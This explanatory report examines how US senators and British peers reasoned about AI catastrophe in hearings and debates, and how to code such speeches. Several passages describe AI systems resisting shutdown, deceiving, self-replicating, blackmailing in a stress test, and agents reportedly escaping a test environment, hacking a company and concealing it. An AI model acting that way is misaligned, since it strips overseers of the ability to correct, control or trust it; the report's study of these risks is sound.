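# What parliamentary debates and hearings show about how legislators reason about AI catastrophe

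## What legislative records contain and how to read them for reasoning

Since 2023, legislators in several countries have debated on the record whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people, escape human control or end humanity. Most of this debate was in the US Congress and the British Parliament, with less in the European Parliament, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all early figures in computing, wrote about these dangers in the 1950s and 1960s. The subject reached legislatures after capable chatbots became popular and after AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

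Legislators' speeches, questions, reports and bills are evidence of how people with power, few of them specialists, reason about a danger that has not yet happened. This evidence is hard to interpret because legislators speak for many purposes besides explaining what they think.

### The vocabulary

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society, up to human extinction. Extinction risk, which many speakers call existential risk, is the chance of human extinction alone. The difference matters when reading a speech because evidence that AI could help someone start a pandemic is not yet evidence that AI could kill everyone.

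Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed the best people at nearly all of them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the House of Commons, calls superintelligence hypothetical and notes a continuing dispute over whether it is possible and whether anyone could control it. Speakers who expect superintelligence soon usually argue that it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same with little or no human involvement.

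Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals other than those its makers intended. Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define, but it roughly means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a strict definition: the system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader one, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Read literally, the broader definition may include some products already on sale.

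Legislators' warnings about "losing control" are also ambiguous, because the phrase can mean two things that call for quite different laws. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 separates active loss of control, where a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising oversight because the decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust the machine too much.

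### Two arguments that recur

Legislators often give their argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in a sentence or less. The full argument about a system with the wrong goals is as follows.

1. Companies build AI systems that outperform people and can carry out long plans on their own.
2. Training does not fix a system's goals exactly, so some system ends up with goals its makers did not intend.
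3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after a shutdown. A capable system will therefore tend to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal happens to be.
4. People fail to notice this or fail to stop it, and the system gains enough power that nobody can correct it.
5. What it does with that power kills people or permanently sidelines them.

Nothing here requires malice or consciousness. Simple laboratory experiments illustrate the second step. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The third step, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, rests more on theory.

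Sceptics reject different steps in the chain. Some experts think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A person can also accept the second step but reject the fourth, because sufficient safety measures might control even a misaligned system, as Uuk and colleagues point out. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

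Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the eight properties had some support, but no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Rough reports that in the summer of 2026 AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The reported incident is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a simulation than the studies' findings, but it is still far from a system that nobody can switch off.

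The other recurring argument is that AI could help people make biological weapons, even if the system has no harmful goals of its own. Few people know how to make a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale. An AI system that gives expert help to anyone who asks would enlarge that group, making it more likely to include someone who wants to use such a weapon, and the filters that should refuse these requests sometimes fail. The strength of the argument depends on how much AI adds to what a determined person could get from other sources. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A speaker who says the tests found such help is overstating the evidence. The two arguments also support different remedies, since keeping a model away from the public does a good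 deal to prevent misuse by outsiders but much less to address a system whose own goals are the problem.

### Kinds of record

A floor speech, which a member gives to the whole chamber, is the closest thing in the record to a legislator's own extended argument. The speaker chooses the claims and their order and usually isn't cross-examined, though staff may have written the speech.

In a US committee hearing, members question witnesses. House rules give each member five minutes per witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, so witnesses make most of the factual claims and legislators mostly ask questions. Some of these questions are accusations, such as "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?", an example from *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025). A hearing is good evidence of what members heard and which worries they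 thought worth raising in their limited time, but weaker evidence of what they concluded. Official transcripts typically appear two months to two years after the hearing, and committees need not publish them at all, so a reader studying hearings from late 2026 may have to work from video, written testimony and press accounts.

People may speak more frankly in closed forums, such as the ones senators held on AI in late 2023, but outsiders learn only what participants choose to repeat.

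The House of Lords, the unelected chamber at Westminster, has a format called the question for short debate. In a one-hour debate, the 2007 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* guarantees 10 minutes to the member who asks the question and 12 to the minister. The other speakers split the remaining 38 minutes equally, so if there are nine of them, each has about four. (The chamber took up changes to the format in September 2025, so these shares may have changed.) In four minutes a speaker can name a threat, cite an authority or two and ask for something, but does not have time to answer anyone else. In a debate on AI risks on 8 January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones apologised that there was "too little time" to acknowledge other contributions (*AI Systems*, 2026, in Hansard, Parliament's official report of its debates). Readers should therefore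 not assume that when a weak claim goes unrebutted in a short debate, the other speakers accepted it.

Oral questions are even more restricted. Under the same Companion, a minister's first answer should generally not exceed 75 words, and follow-up questions should make no more than two points and state no opinions. Peers do not always follow these rules. In January 2026 they heard a complaint that too many questions were turning into statements (Hansard, *Arrangement of Business*, 2026). An oral question mostly shows what a member wants the government to commit to.

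A select committee is a cross-party group of members who take evidence, often for months, and then agree a report. These reports contain the fullest reasoning in any Westminster record and cite sources that readers can check, but the agreed text doesn't show which member believed which sentence. A private member's bill comes from a member who is not a minister, and it rarely becomes law. It is useful as evidence because its drafters have to settle details that a speech can leave out. To ban superintelligence, for example, they have to define it and name somebody to enforce the ban.

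### What bends the record

Committees in the US House of Representatives choose their witnesses, sometimes to cover all reasonable views and sometimes to present only particular ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide to arranging witnesses. They may also set the order of testimony to best convey the committee's intent, and they place celebrities with press coverage in mind. The minority party can demand a day for its own witnesses, but the majority judges what testimony is relevant.

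*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this selection is detectable in what members say. It used computer analysis to measure how closely members' arguments resembled those of the witnesses in 26 congressional hearings on abortion and 14 on genetically modified organisms. In the abortion hearings, Republicans' arguments matched the witnesses' more closely when Republicans held the majority, and so largely controlled the invitations. The effect was absent in the hearings on modified organisms. Forty hearings is a small sample, and it is unclear which of the two subjects AI catastrophe will resemble. It looked like a technical matter in 2023, but if it becomes a partisan one, the choice of witnesses deserves more suspicion.

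Outside groups also help prepare speeches. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, for example, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for support "in preparing this speech" (Westminster Brief, *Lord Fairfax of Cameron*). Such help does not make an argument wrong, but five speakers who cite the same statistic may all be relying on one source.

The US House began televising its floor debates in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, and members have since had reason to speak to voters, donors and journalists as much as to each other. A frightening remark about extinction, or one mocking that fear, may spread further than a careful one.

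The largest gap in the record is the members who don't speak. Congress has 535 voting members, and a debate with a dozen speakers samples only those who cared enough to attend. Counting speeches will overstate how much a legislature worries about AI, or how firmly it dismisses the worry, depending on who signed up. A speech reliably shows the reasoning a legislator was willing to defend in public, but not necessarily what the legislator believes. A member may privately fear extinction but talk publicly about jobs because voters ask about them. Another may repeat a warning as a courtesy to the colleague who called the debate.

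### What studies of congressional language found

Researchers have tried to measure some of this at scale, though mostly in material from before the AI debates. In *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024) studied 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They chose 49 keywords for evidence-based language, such as "fact" and "proof", and 35 for intuition-based language, such as "guess" and "believe". A model trained on the speeches turned words into vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The researchers then scored each speech by its similarity to the evidence keywords minus its similarity to the intuition keywords. A positive score means evidence language outweighs intuition language.

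The scores peaked in 1975–76 and have since fallen in both parties to the lowest level in the series, with medians of −0.435 for Democrats and −0.753 for Republicans in the 2021–22 session. Aroyehun and colleagues suggest several causes, including television and party leaders' control over who speaks. The scores measure style, so a member who says "I believe" before accurately summarizing a laboratory result is using intuition language, and one who calls a false claim a proven fact is using evidence language. The trend therefore gives some reason to expect speeches about AI to cite little evidence, but it doesn't show whether a given speech is right.

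There are two large collections of hearings. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled *CoCoHD*, which covers 32,697 hearings of 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. They tested it on energy policy, labelling 1,000 sentences by their stance on fossil fuels. C-QUERI is smaller, with 16,130 hearings from the 108th to the 117th Congress (2003 to early 2022), but it separates questions from answers. Rudra and colleagues used this separation to study whether a question reveals the questioner's party.

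A legislator's wording gives slight evidence of party. With speakers' names removed, Rudra and colleagues' model identified the party correctly 59 per cent of the time, against about 52 per cent for always naming the party with more questions. The gain varied widely between committees, from about seven points on the judiciary committees to less than half a point on the Senate's commerce and science committee, which also handles technology. Rudra and colleagues suggest that the parties' language differs most where they frame an issue differently, which need not be where their conflict is strongest. Two members can question opposite targets in the same style and with equal hostility. Party is therefore a poor guide to what a legislator argued about AI, and finding that out generally requires reading the speeches.

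### Coding a speech

Irani and colleagues define an argument as a claim with at least one premise in support. By that definition, "AI could end humanity" is only a claim. To see how speakers support their claims, a reader can record for each speech the threat the speaker names, the source they cite, the inference they draw and the remedy they ask for.

"A recent study found that AI models will blackmail people to get their way. If they do that now, we shall have no hope of controlling them once they are cleverer than we are. The Government must therefore seek an international moratorium on superintelligence."

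| Part | What the speaker offers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat named | Loss of control through misalignment | Whether the speaker means extinction or something smaller |
| Source cited | "A recent study" | Which study, and what its researchers did |
| Inference drawn | From today's models to future superintelligence | Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere, and in stronger systems |
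| Remedy asked for | A moratorium, meaning an agreed halt | Who would agree to it, and how anyone would verify it |

The House of Lords Library briefing describes a study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail when researchers stress-tested them in a hypothetical corporate setting. The speaker says models "will" do this, but the study found only that they did so under a stress test. The speaker's inference has even less support. "No hope" leaves out any safeguards that might work on a misaligned system, and the study tested existing models, which the proposed moratorium would not affect. A listener could accept the speaker's first sentence and conclude only that companies should not let current models run unsupervised. These flaws don't show that the moratorium is wrong, since there may be better arguments for it.

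The same four questions apply to a legislator who dismisses the danger. Suppose the speaker says that the blackmail happened only in a contrived test and that Parliament should therefore leave AI alone. This account of the evidence is more accurate, but the speaker infers that the danger won't arise because it hasn't been shown yet. Uuk and colleagues warn against this inference, because weak evidence about current systems does not limit what stronger ones may do. If the speaker adds that regulation would hand the lead to China, that claim describes a second threat and needs its own source.

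Coders will sometimes disagree, most often about the inference, because speakers tend to leave it unstated. When Hiray and colleagues labelled their energy sentences, two people worked independently and a third settled the conflicts. A single reader lacks this check and does best to quote the words that support each judgement.

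## Congress in 2023 and 2024: extinction risk is heard and then set aside

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee began a series of hearings on AI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said the aim was to "write the rules of AI". Over the next year and a half, senators heard company heads and leading scientists describe ways AI might kill people on an enormous scale. Some senators took the risk seriously, but Congress passed no law on it.

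### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Thirteen senators attended, several from outside the subcommittee. None of the three witnesses mentioned extinction in their opening remarks, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for licensing and testing of models above a capability threshold. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, warned of lies and manipulation on a scale that would threaten democracy. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

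Blumenthal raised extinction himself. He quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said jobs were his own "biggest nightmare" and asked Altman what his was. The remark doesn't mention employment, but Altman answered as if it did. He predicted that better jobs would replace the old ones and called GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery then described IBM's training courses.

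Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Given the chance to reply by Blumenthal, Altman said he feared that his industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, but he named none of them. Blumenthal then passed to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who asked whether language models could be used to sway elections. Blumenthal had narrowed the question, but Altman, who was under oath, did not use either of his two chances to widen it again.

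John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closer to asking about catastrophe directly. He told the witnesses to assume three hypotheses:

1. Many members of Congress do not understand AI.
2. This may not stop Congress from regulating AI in a way that hurts the technology.
3. There is likely "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" that could use AI, intentionally or not, to "kill all of us".

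Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He never said he believed the third hypothesis, which concerns malicious or reckless people, not a system with goals of its own. Together with the second, it poses a dilemma, because the danger could be extreme and Congress could still make things worse.

Montgomery called for transparency, impact assessments and a definition of the highest-risk uses. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. He also proposed funding for safety research and an agency with the power to recall products. Only Altman tied his answer to the third hypothesis. He wanted independent audits, tests for dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet, and an agency to license the most capable models. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he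 would be qualified to administer such rules and whether he made a lot of money.

Several senators liked the idea of an agency or a licence. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared a licence to the permission a company needs to build a nuclear power plant. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences for models approaching AGI, not for what models could already do, and she agreed. But most of the senators who wanted a regulator had other reasons. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said Congress "absolutely" had to create one, but the issues he listed for it to address were privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation, which would give it little reason to test whether a model can copy itself.

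Near the end of the hearing, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the emphasis on current risks was appropriate but asked senators to make time for later ones too. Blumenthal said the greater dangers might be closer than many people realized. Hawley then read out his own list of harms: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and degraded elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and continued without waiting for an answer.

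Hawley then brought up an open letter from March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He described it as a moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman opposed a pause with a fixed length, and Montgomery doubted that one was practical. Hawley, the senator most open to the idea, asked Montgomery whether a pause wouldn't help companies develop safety standards.

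Blumenthal rejected a pause because "the world won't wait" and adversaries were moving ahead. This is the race argument, that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would then lead. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that no one would pause because there was no enforcement body. That is a good objection to relying on a letter, but it is weaker coming from a senator, who can vote to create one, though not one that binds other countries.

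### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Before the next hearing on catastrophic risk, the extinction statement of May 2023 came out and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Only five senators attended the hearing. Blumenthal's opening remarks were quite different from those he made in May. According to the official transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published in 2024, he spoke of AI that resists being turned off, of pandemic-grade viruses and of "potentially even human extinction". He said the witnesses had given "objective, fact-based views" of these dangers. A few minutes later he added that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

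All three witnesses made claims about catastrophe in their opening statements.

| Witness | Claim | Remedies proposed | What senators did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | In two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for large biological attacks; truly autonomous models might later threaten humanity | Secure the supply of AI chips; test models before release; fund research on testing | Blumenthal took up biological risk and testing; Hawley asked about Taiwan's chip factories and Google's stake in Anthropic |
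| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist at the University of Montreal | Human-level AI might be only a few years away, and people might lose control of superhuman systems | Licences; much more safety research; secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI | Blumenthal made research on defences part of his case for an agency |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley | Nobody yet knows how to keep power over machines more capable than people | A kill switch; forced recall of systems that break the rules; no algorithms that can decide to kill people | Blumenthal asked about "safety brakes"; others asked about labelling, privacy and music |

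Russell gave the fullest argument about loss of control. He described what he called the King Midas problem, in which engineers give a system a fixed objective that leaves out something important, and the system pursues it anyway. His example was social media algorithms, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which he said learned to do this by manipulating users. He added that nobody knows what objectives language models have.

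Blumenthal compared the testimony to "a siren blaring". But his first question was about threats to the 2024 election, because there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". The witnesses spoke at length about deepfakes, watermarks and fake accounts. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, continued with election advertising and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, described how the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

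Hawley feared a different catastrophe, a "true nightmare" in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He therefore pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. This line of questioning challenged Amodei's proposals, which assume that a responsible company can be trusted with a dangerous model if the model passes the right tests, because Hawley doubted the companies themselves.

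In the second round Blumenthal returned to "superhuman AI" and said all the witnesses agreed it was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but they had not. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological weapons, and he expected truly autonomous models somewhat later. Bengio replied that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away. Blumenthal had attached the nearest date to the most frightening outcome. He then asked whether people could develop countermeasures in time and whether a government body should do that work, which was still one of the best questions in either hearing.

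Amodei said that measuring the danger had to come first, since otherwise any regulator would be a rubber stamp. Bengio estimated, without explaining his calculation, that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". Russell doubted that any agency could match the money going into AGI, which he put at about $10 billion a month. He preferred forced recalls, because a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to understand how it works. He also suggested redesigning computers so that they run only code they can prove is safe.

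Amodei's claim about biology had the most evidence behind it. He described six months of work with biosecurity experts, who found that existing models could fill in some steps of weapons production that are missing from textbooks and Google, though "incompletely and unreliably". He said the two-to-three-year date was an extrapolation from this work. It has held up fairly well as a forecast of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that by 2025 several companies could not rule out that their own models could provide such help.

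Blumenthal again dismissed a pause, comparing AI to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell had signed the letter calling for a pause, but instead of asking them to defend it, he asked which countries were America's closest competitors. Russell named Britain first and said that people had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, whose companies were mostly building copies of American systems. His description was fair for 2023, and it went against the race argument that would dominate the subject in Congress two years later.

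Accounts of the hearing emphasized different topics. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety laws, praised a "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Senator Josh Hawley's office highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In May, the same office had put election integrity and company liability in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

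### Did the industry shape what senators believed?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) argues that technology companies used these hearings to shape how senators understood AI, and so which laws seemed reasonable. She studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. The other four dealt with legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

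Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, writing memos as she worked about which shared understandings of AI arose. She drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes's view that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be. She also drew on Langdon Winner, who writes on the politics of technology and holds that a society has most freedom to choose when a technology is new. She found three narratives.

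Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. Leach found that senators often repeated such hopes of tremendous benefits without the qualification. She argues that promising benefits of that size makes almost any present harm seem worth bearing.

One argument against slowing AI was that it is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, said the genie was already out of the bottle. If nobody can stop the technology, a law to slow it looks pointless, and legislators can only manage the results.

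Leach calls the idea that American AI serves American values "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, contrasted China's "state-driven" regulation with a "market-driven" American tradition. This framing makes strict rules seem foreign and makes something like Montgomery's "precision regulation", which restricts uses of the technology but not the technology itself, seem natural.

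The narratives clearly appear in the transcripts. It is harder to establish whether senators got them from the companies, and Leach's count of witnesses does not settle it. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but her own list has 21 names. It labels eight of them only as industry. The total rises to 13 if it includes everyone with any industry label, such as academics with company ties and former employees. The industry was well represented, but her abstract's word "overwhelmingly" is accurate only on the broader count. None of the 21 came from a trade union, which is odd given how often senators named jobs as their great fear.

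The order of events also weakens one of Leach's examples. She pairs Dally's genie with Booker's use of the same image to show a senator sharing the industry's logic. But Booker said it in May, before any witness had used the phrase at that hearing, and Dally testified in September. Her example of nationalism fits the order better, because Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, spoke of AI that strengthens open markets and democracy after Altman had told the same hearing that democratic values required American leadership.

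The outside scientists are a harder test for Leach's argument. If the industry had controlled the discussion, the academic witnesses should have made its case. They partly did when they spoke about benefits. Leach quotes Russell valuing AGI at $14 quadrillion, but she leaves out what he said next, that Turing had expected machines to take control and that people had ignored the warning. Russell also wanted recalls severe enough to put a company out of business. Bengio said governments should stop the release of more large pretrained models, and that for-profit companies should not run the research on defences against rogue AI. Marcus told senators not to accept "trust us" from big technology companies. Leach labels both Marcus and Bengio as partly industry, but it would be strange for an industry to promote these positions.

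The companies also wanted different things. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency and IBM argued against one. Anthropic wanted compulsory testing and had no preference about who ran it. Altman and Blumenthal both rejected a general pause. Leach writes that neither would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power, but Blumenthal called for licences, audits and a regulator with real enforcement powers.

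A defender of Leach could reply that a large company can want licensing because smaller rivals can't afford a licence. Marcus warned of this in May, and Altman himself named burdens on small firms as a danger of regulation. So the transcripts alone don't show whether Altman was acting for or against OpenAI's interests when he asked for rules.

Leach has no section on the considerable limits of her method. She reports no second coder and no count of how often each narrative appeared, so a reader cannot tell how typical her quotations are. Catastrophe is not one of her themes, though it took up much of the July hearing. She also assumes that AI models only copy patterns and will never do what the companies promise, but later progress in AI has made that assumption outdated. Her most useful finding for the study of catastrophe is that senators who accepted that AI might be extremely dangerous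 treated its pace as inevitable. They therefore never had to weigh the most direct remedy on its merits.

### The closed forums and the roadmap

The subcommittee's hearing of 12 September 2023 had witnesses from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Boston University's law school. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists accountability, content moderation, children's safety, national security, the workforce, competition and intellectual property as the topics, but not catastrophe. The next day, as Gabby Miller noted in *Transcript* (2023), the Senate's attention moved to the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat.

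Schumer, one other Democrat and two Republicans ran the forums as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. After three briefings in the summer, one of them classified, they held nine forums that autumn with more than 150 experts. Senators moderated so that the experts could challenge each other. The eighth forum was on safeguarding against AI risks and the ninth was on national security. This format was better for testing claims about extinction than seven-minute rounds of questions, but the public could not watch. Few exchanges became public. One did so through an interested party, an IBM lobbyist, who later told reporters that Montgomery had said at one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing regime.

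In May 2024 the group published its conclusions as a 31-page "roadmap" for Senate committees. In the introduction, the four senators list "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had brought them together, alongside effects on the workforce, existing law and national security. Their recommendations on innovation are much more concrete. They ask Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure they took from an earlier national commission.

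The group gave misuse some practical attention. It supported funding for assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse, for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens, and for the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing models. These measures address catastrophic risk, though critics of the roadmap tended to overlook them. But the funding put no duties on companies that build dangerous models, and the group mostly encouraged committees to consider their own legislation to create such duties.

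In June 2024 the complaints reached the press. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* that the roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risk just once, in a note that some participants at one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The count misses the "doomsday scenarios" in the introduction, but even two brief mentions are not much after nine forums.

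Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, told the paper that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could have "existential" consequences. In April he had published a framework with the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas and the independent Angus King of Maine. They proposed that a federal agency or coordinating body enforce safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The safeguards would apply "to only the very largest and most advanced models", and officials would review them regularly as threats changed.

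In the framework, the four senators were willing to regulate models before anyone had been harmed, which went further than the working group's proposal. Their four threats include the weapons Amodei had warned about at the July hearing, but not the loss of human control that Bengio and Russell had warned about. This made the proposal easier to defend, because governments already had experts on the threats it covered. Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, from the second half of 2023, was broader. It would have required developers of advanced models to register with a federal agency that could audit the models and issue licences.

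In the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, had signed the 2023 extinction statement but was working on a narrower problem. He and Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, had put a provision into the annual defence bill that required a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. He said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that a government that waits for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI will almost certainly regulate too late. His argument is strongest for irreversible harms. It is less useful for deciding what the rules should be, which was the part Lieu found complicated.

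### Why attention faded

Romney expected no law in 2024 because the Senate moves "as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. The calendar also affected which dangers senators discussed. From the first hearing they had worried about false information in the 2024 campaign, a harm that would come at a known time and affect them directly. Amodei's forecast, by contrast, was for 2025 or 2026, and Bengio's might have been for the 2040s.

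Senators also compared AI to social media. In May 2023 Blumenthal, Graham, Coons, Booker and Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, all said that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. The comparison made them want to act early, which suited a warning about catastrophe. But their experience with social media concerned children, privacy, false information and the companies' immunity from lawsuits, so they looked for the same problems in AI. Hawley's favourite remedy, letting injured people sue, came from that experience too. It can work for a family harmed by a chatbot, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to bring a case, or no company able to pay.

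The companies' disagreement made doubts about extinction risk somewhat easier to defend. IBM told legislators that fears of extinction were overblown and that courts could deal with the harms. It and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023, on AI among other subjects. Roll Call cited such doubts in the industry as one reason the risk was played down, which is plausible, though nobody has shown that lobbying changed the roadmap. The working group's search for consensus may be enough to explain the outcome, since the experts in the room did not agree about extinction.

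The subcommittee still held a hearing on insiders' perspectives in September 2024, with a former OpenAI researcher among the witnesses. By then the main American fight over a frontier AI law was about California's SB 1047, and none of the proposals in Congress was moving quickly. In January 2025 Romney, the framework's best-known sponsor, retired, and the chairman who backed the licensing plan lost his post when Republicans took control of the Senate.

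## Westminster in 2023 and 2024: a safety summit and sceptical committees

The British government took a light approach to AI in its white paper of March 2023, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply, none of them legally binding. By June Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, was planning a global summit on AI safety, and in July his government closed the AI Council, whose job had included promoting AI in business. Parliament changed its position less than the government did. Peers disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI in a long debate that summer, and in February 2024 a Lords committee called the fear exaggerated, although it wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models.

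### The Lords debate of July 2023

On 24 July 2023 the House of Lords debated advanced AI for almost three hours. Hansard (2023) lists 28 speakers, most of whom talked mainly about subjects such as healthcare, copyright, journalism and jobs. About half mentioned some form of catastrophe. The motion only asked the House to "take note" of the subject, so nobody had to vote on any proposal.

Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and crossbencher (a peer without a party), opened with an argument about tail risks, which are unlikely but very bad outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman had used the worst cases of climate change to justify spending heavily now, and Ravensdale applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, comparing its arrival to Cortés's ships appearing off Mexico in 1519. This argument works even if disaster is unlikely, but only if there is reason to believe the spending would help.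 Ravensdale's reason was that governments cannot regulate what they do not understand. He therefore asked for a public AI research agency and legal force for the five principles, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, was the only speaker to make extinction his main subject. In his five minutes, he argued that machine learning had advanced enormously in a decade, while researchers had made no significant progress on controlling systems cleverer than people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founders, thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to 20 years. Fairfax read out the 2023 extinction statement, then asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5 per cent chance of crashing. He didn't say whose estimate he meant, and nobody can base an estimate of human extinction on tests and past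 cases, as engineers can for plane crashes. He proposed measures including audits, incident reporting and public consultation, which were mild given the danger he described.

Fairfax accused people who called all this scaremongering of "transparently just talking their own commercial and corporate book". But the leaders of several AI companies had signed the statement he had just read out, and the sceptics in the chamber gave reasons that were not commercial. Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist who spoke next, doubted the existential threat because he thought science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. That is a reason to doubt that AI could do science alone, but a system might do great harm without replacing those institutions. Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, had heard on a podcast that half of leading AI researchers put the chance of extinction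 at 10 per cent or more. He found this alarming but saw no existential threat while the focus was on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. ChatGPT already fitted that description badly, and the focus is no longer on narrow AI.

Lord Skidelsky, an economic historian, also distrusted the scientists' warnings, saying he did not "quite buy the story of all those repentant Frankensteins". But he took the military race seriously. He said no state had an incentive to stop funding AI that promised it an advantage, so a pause in the middle of the race was impossible and "the race itself has to stop". In May Senator Blumenthal had cited the same race as a reason to dismiss a pause. Skidelsky thought international cooperation was the only way out of the race, though he admitted there was very little cooperation.

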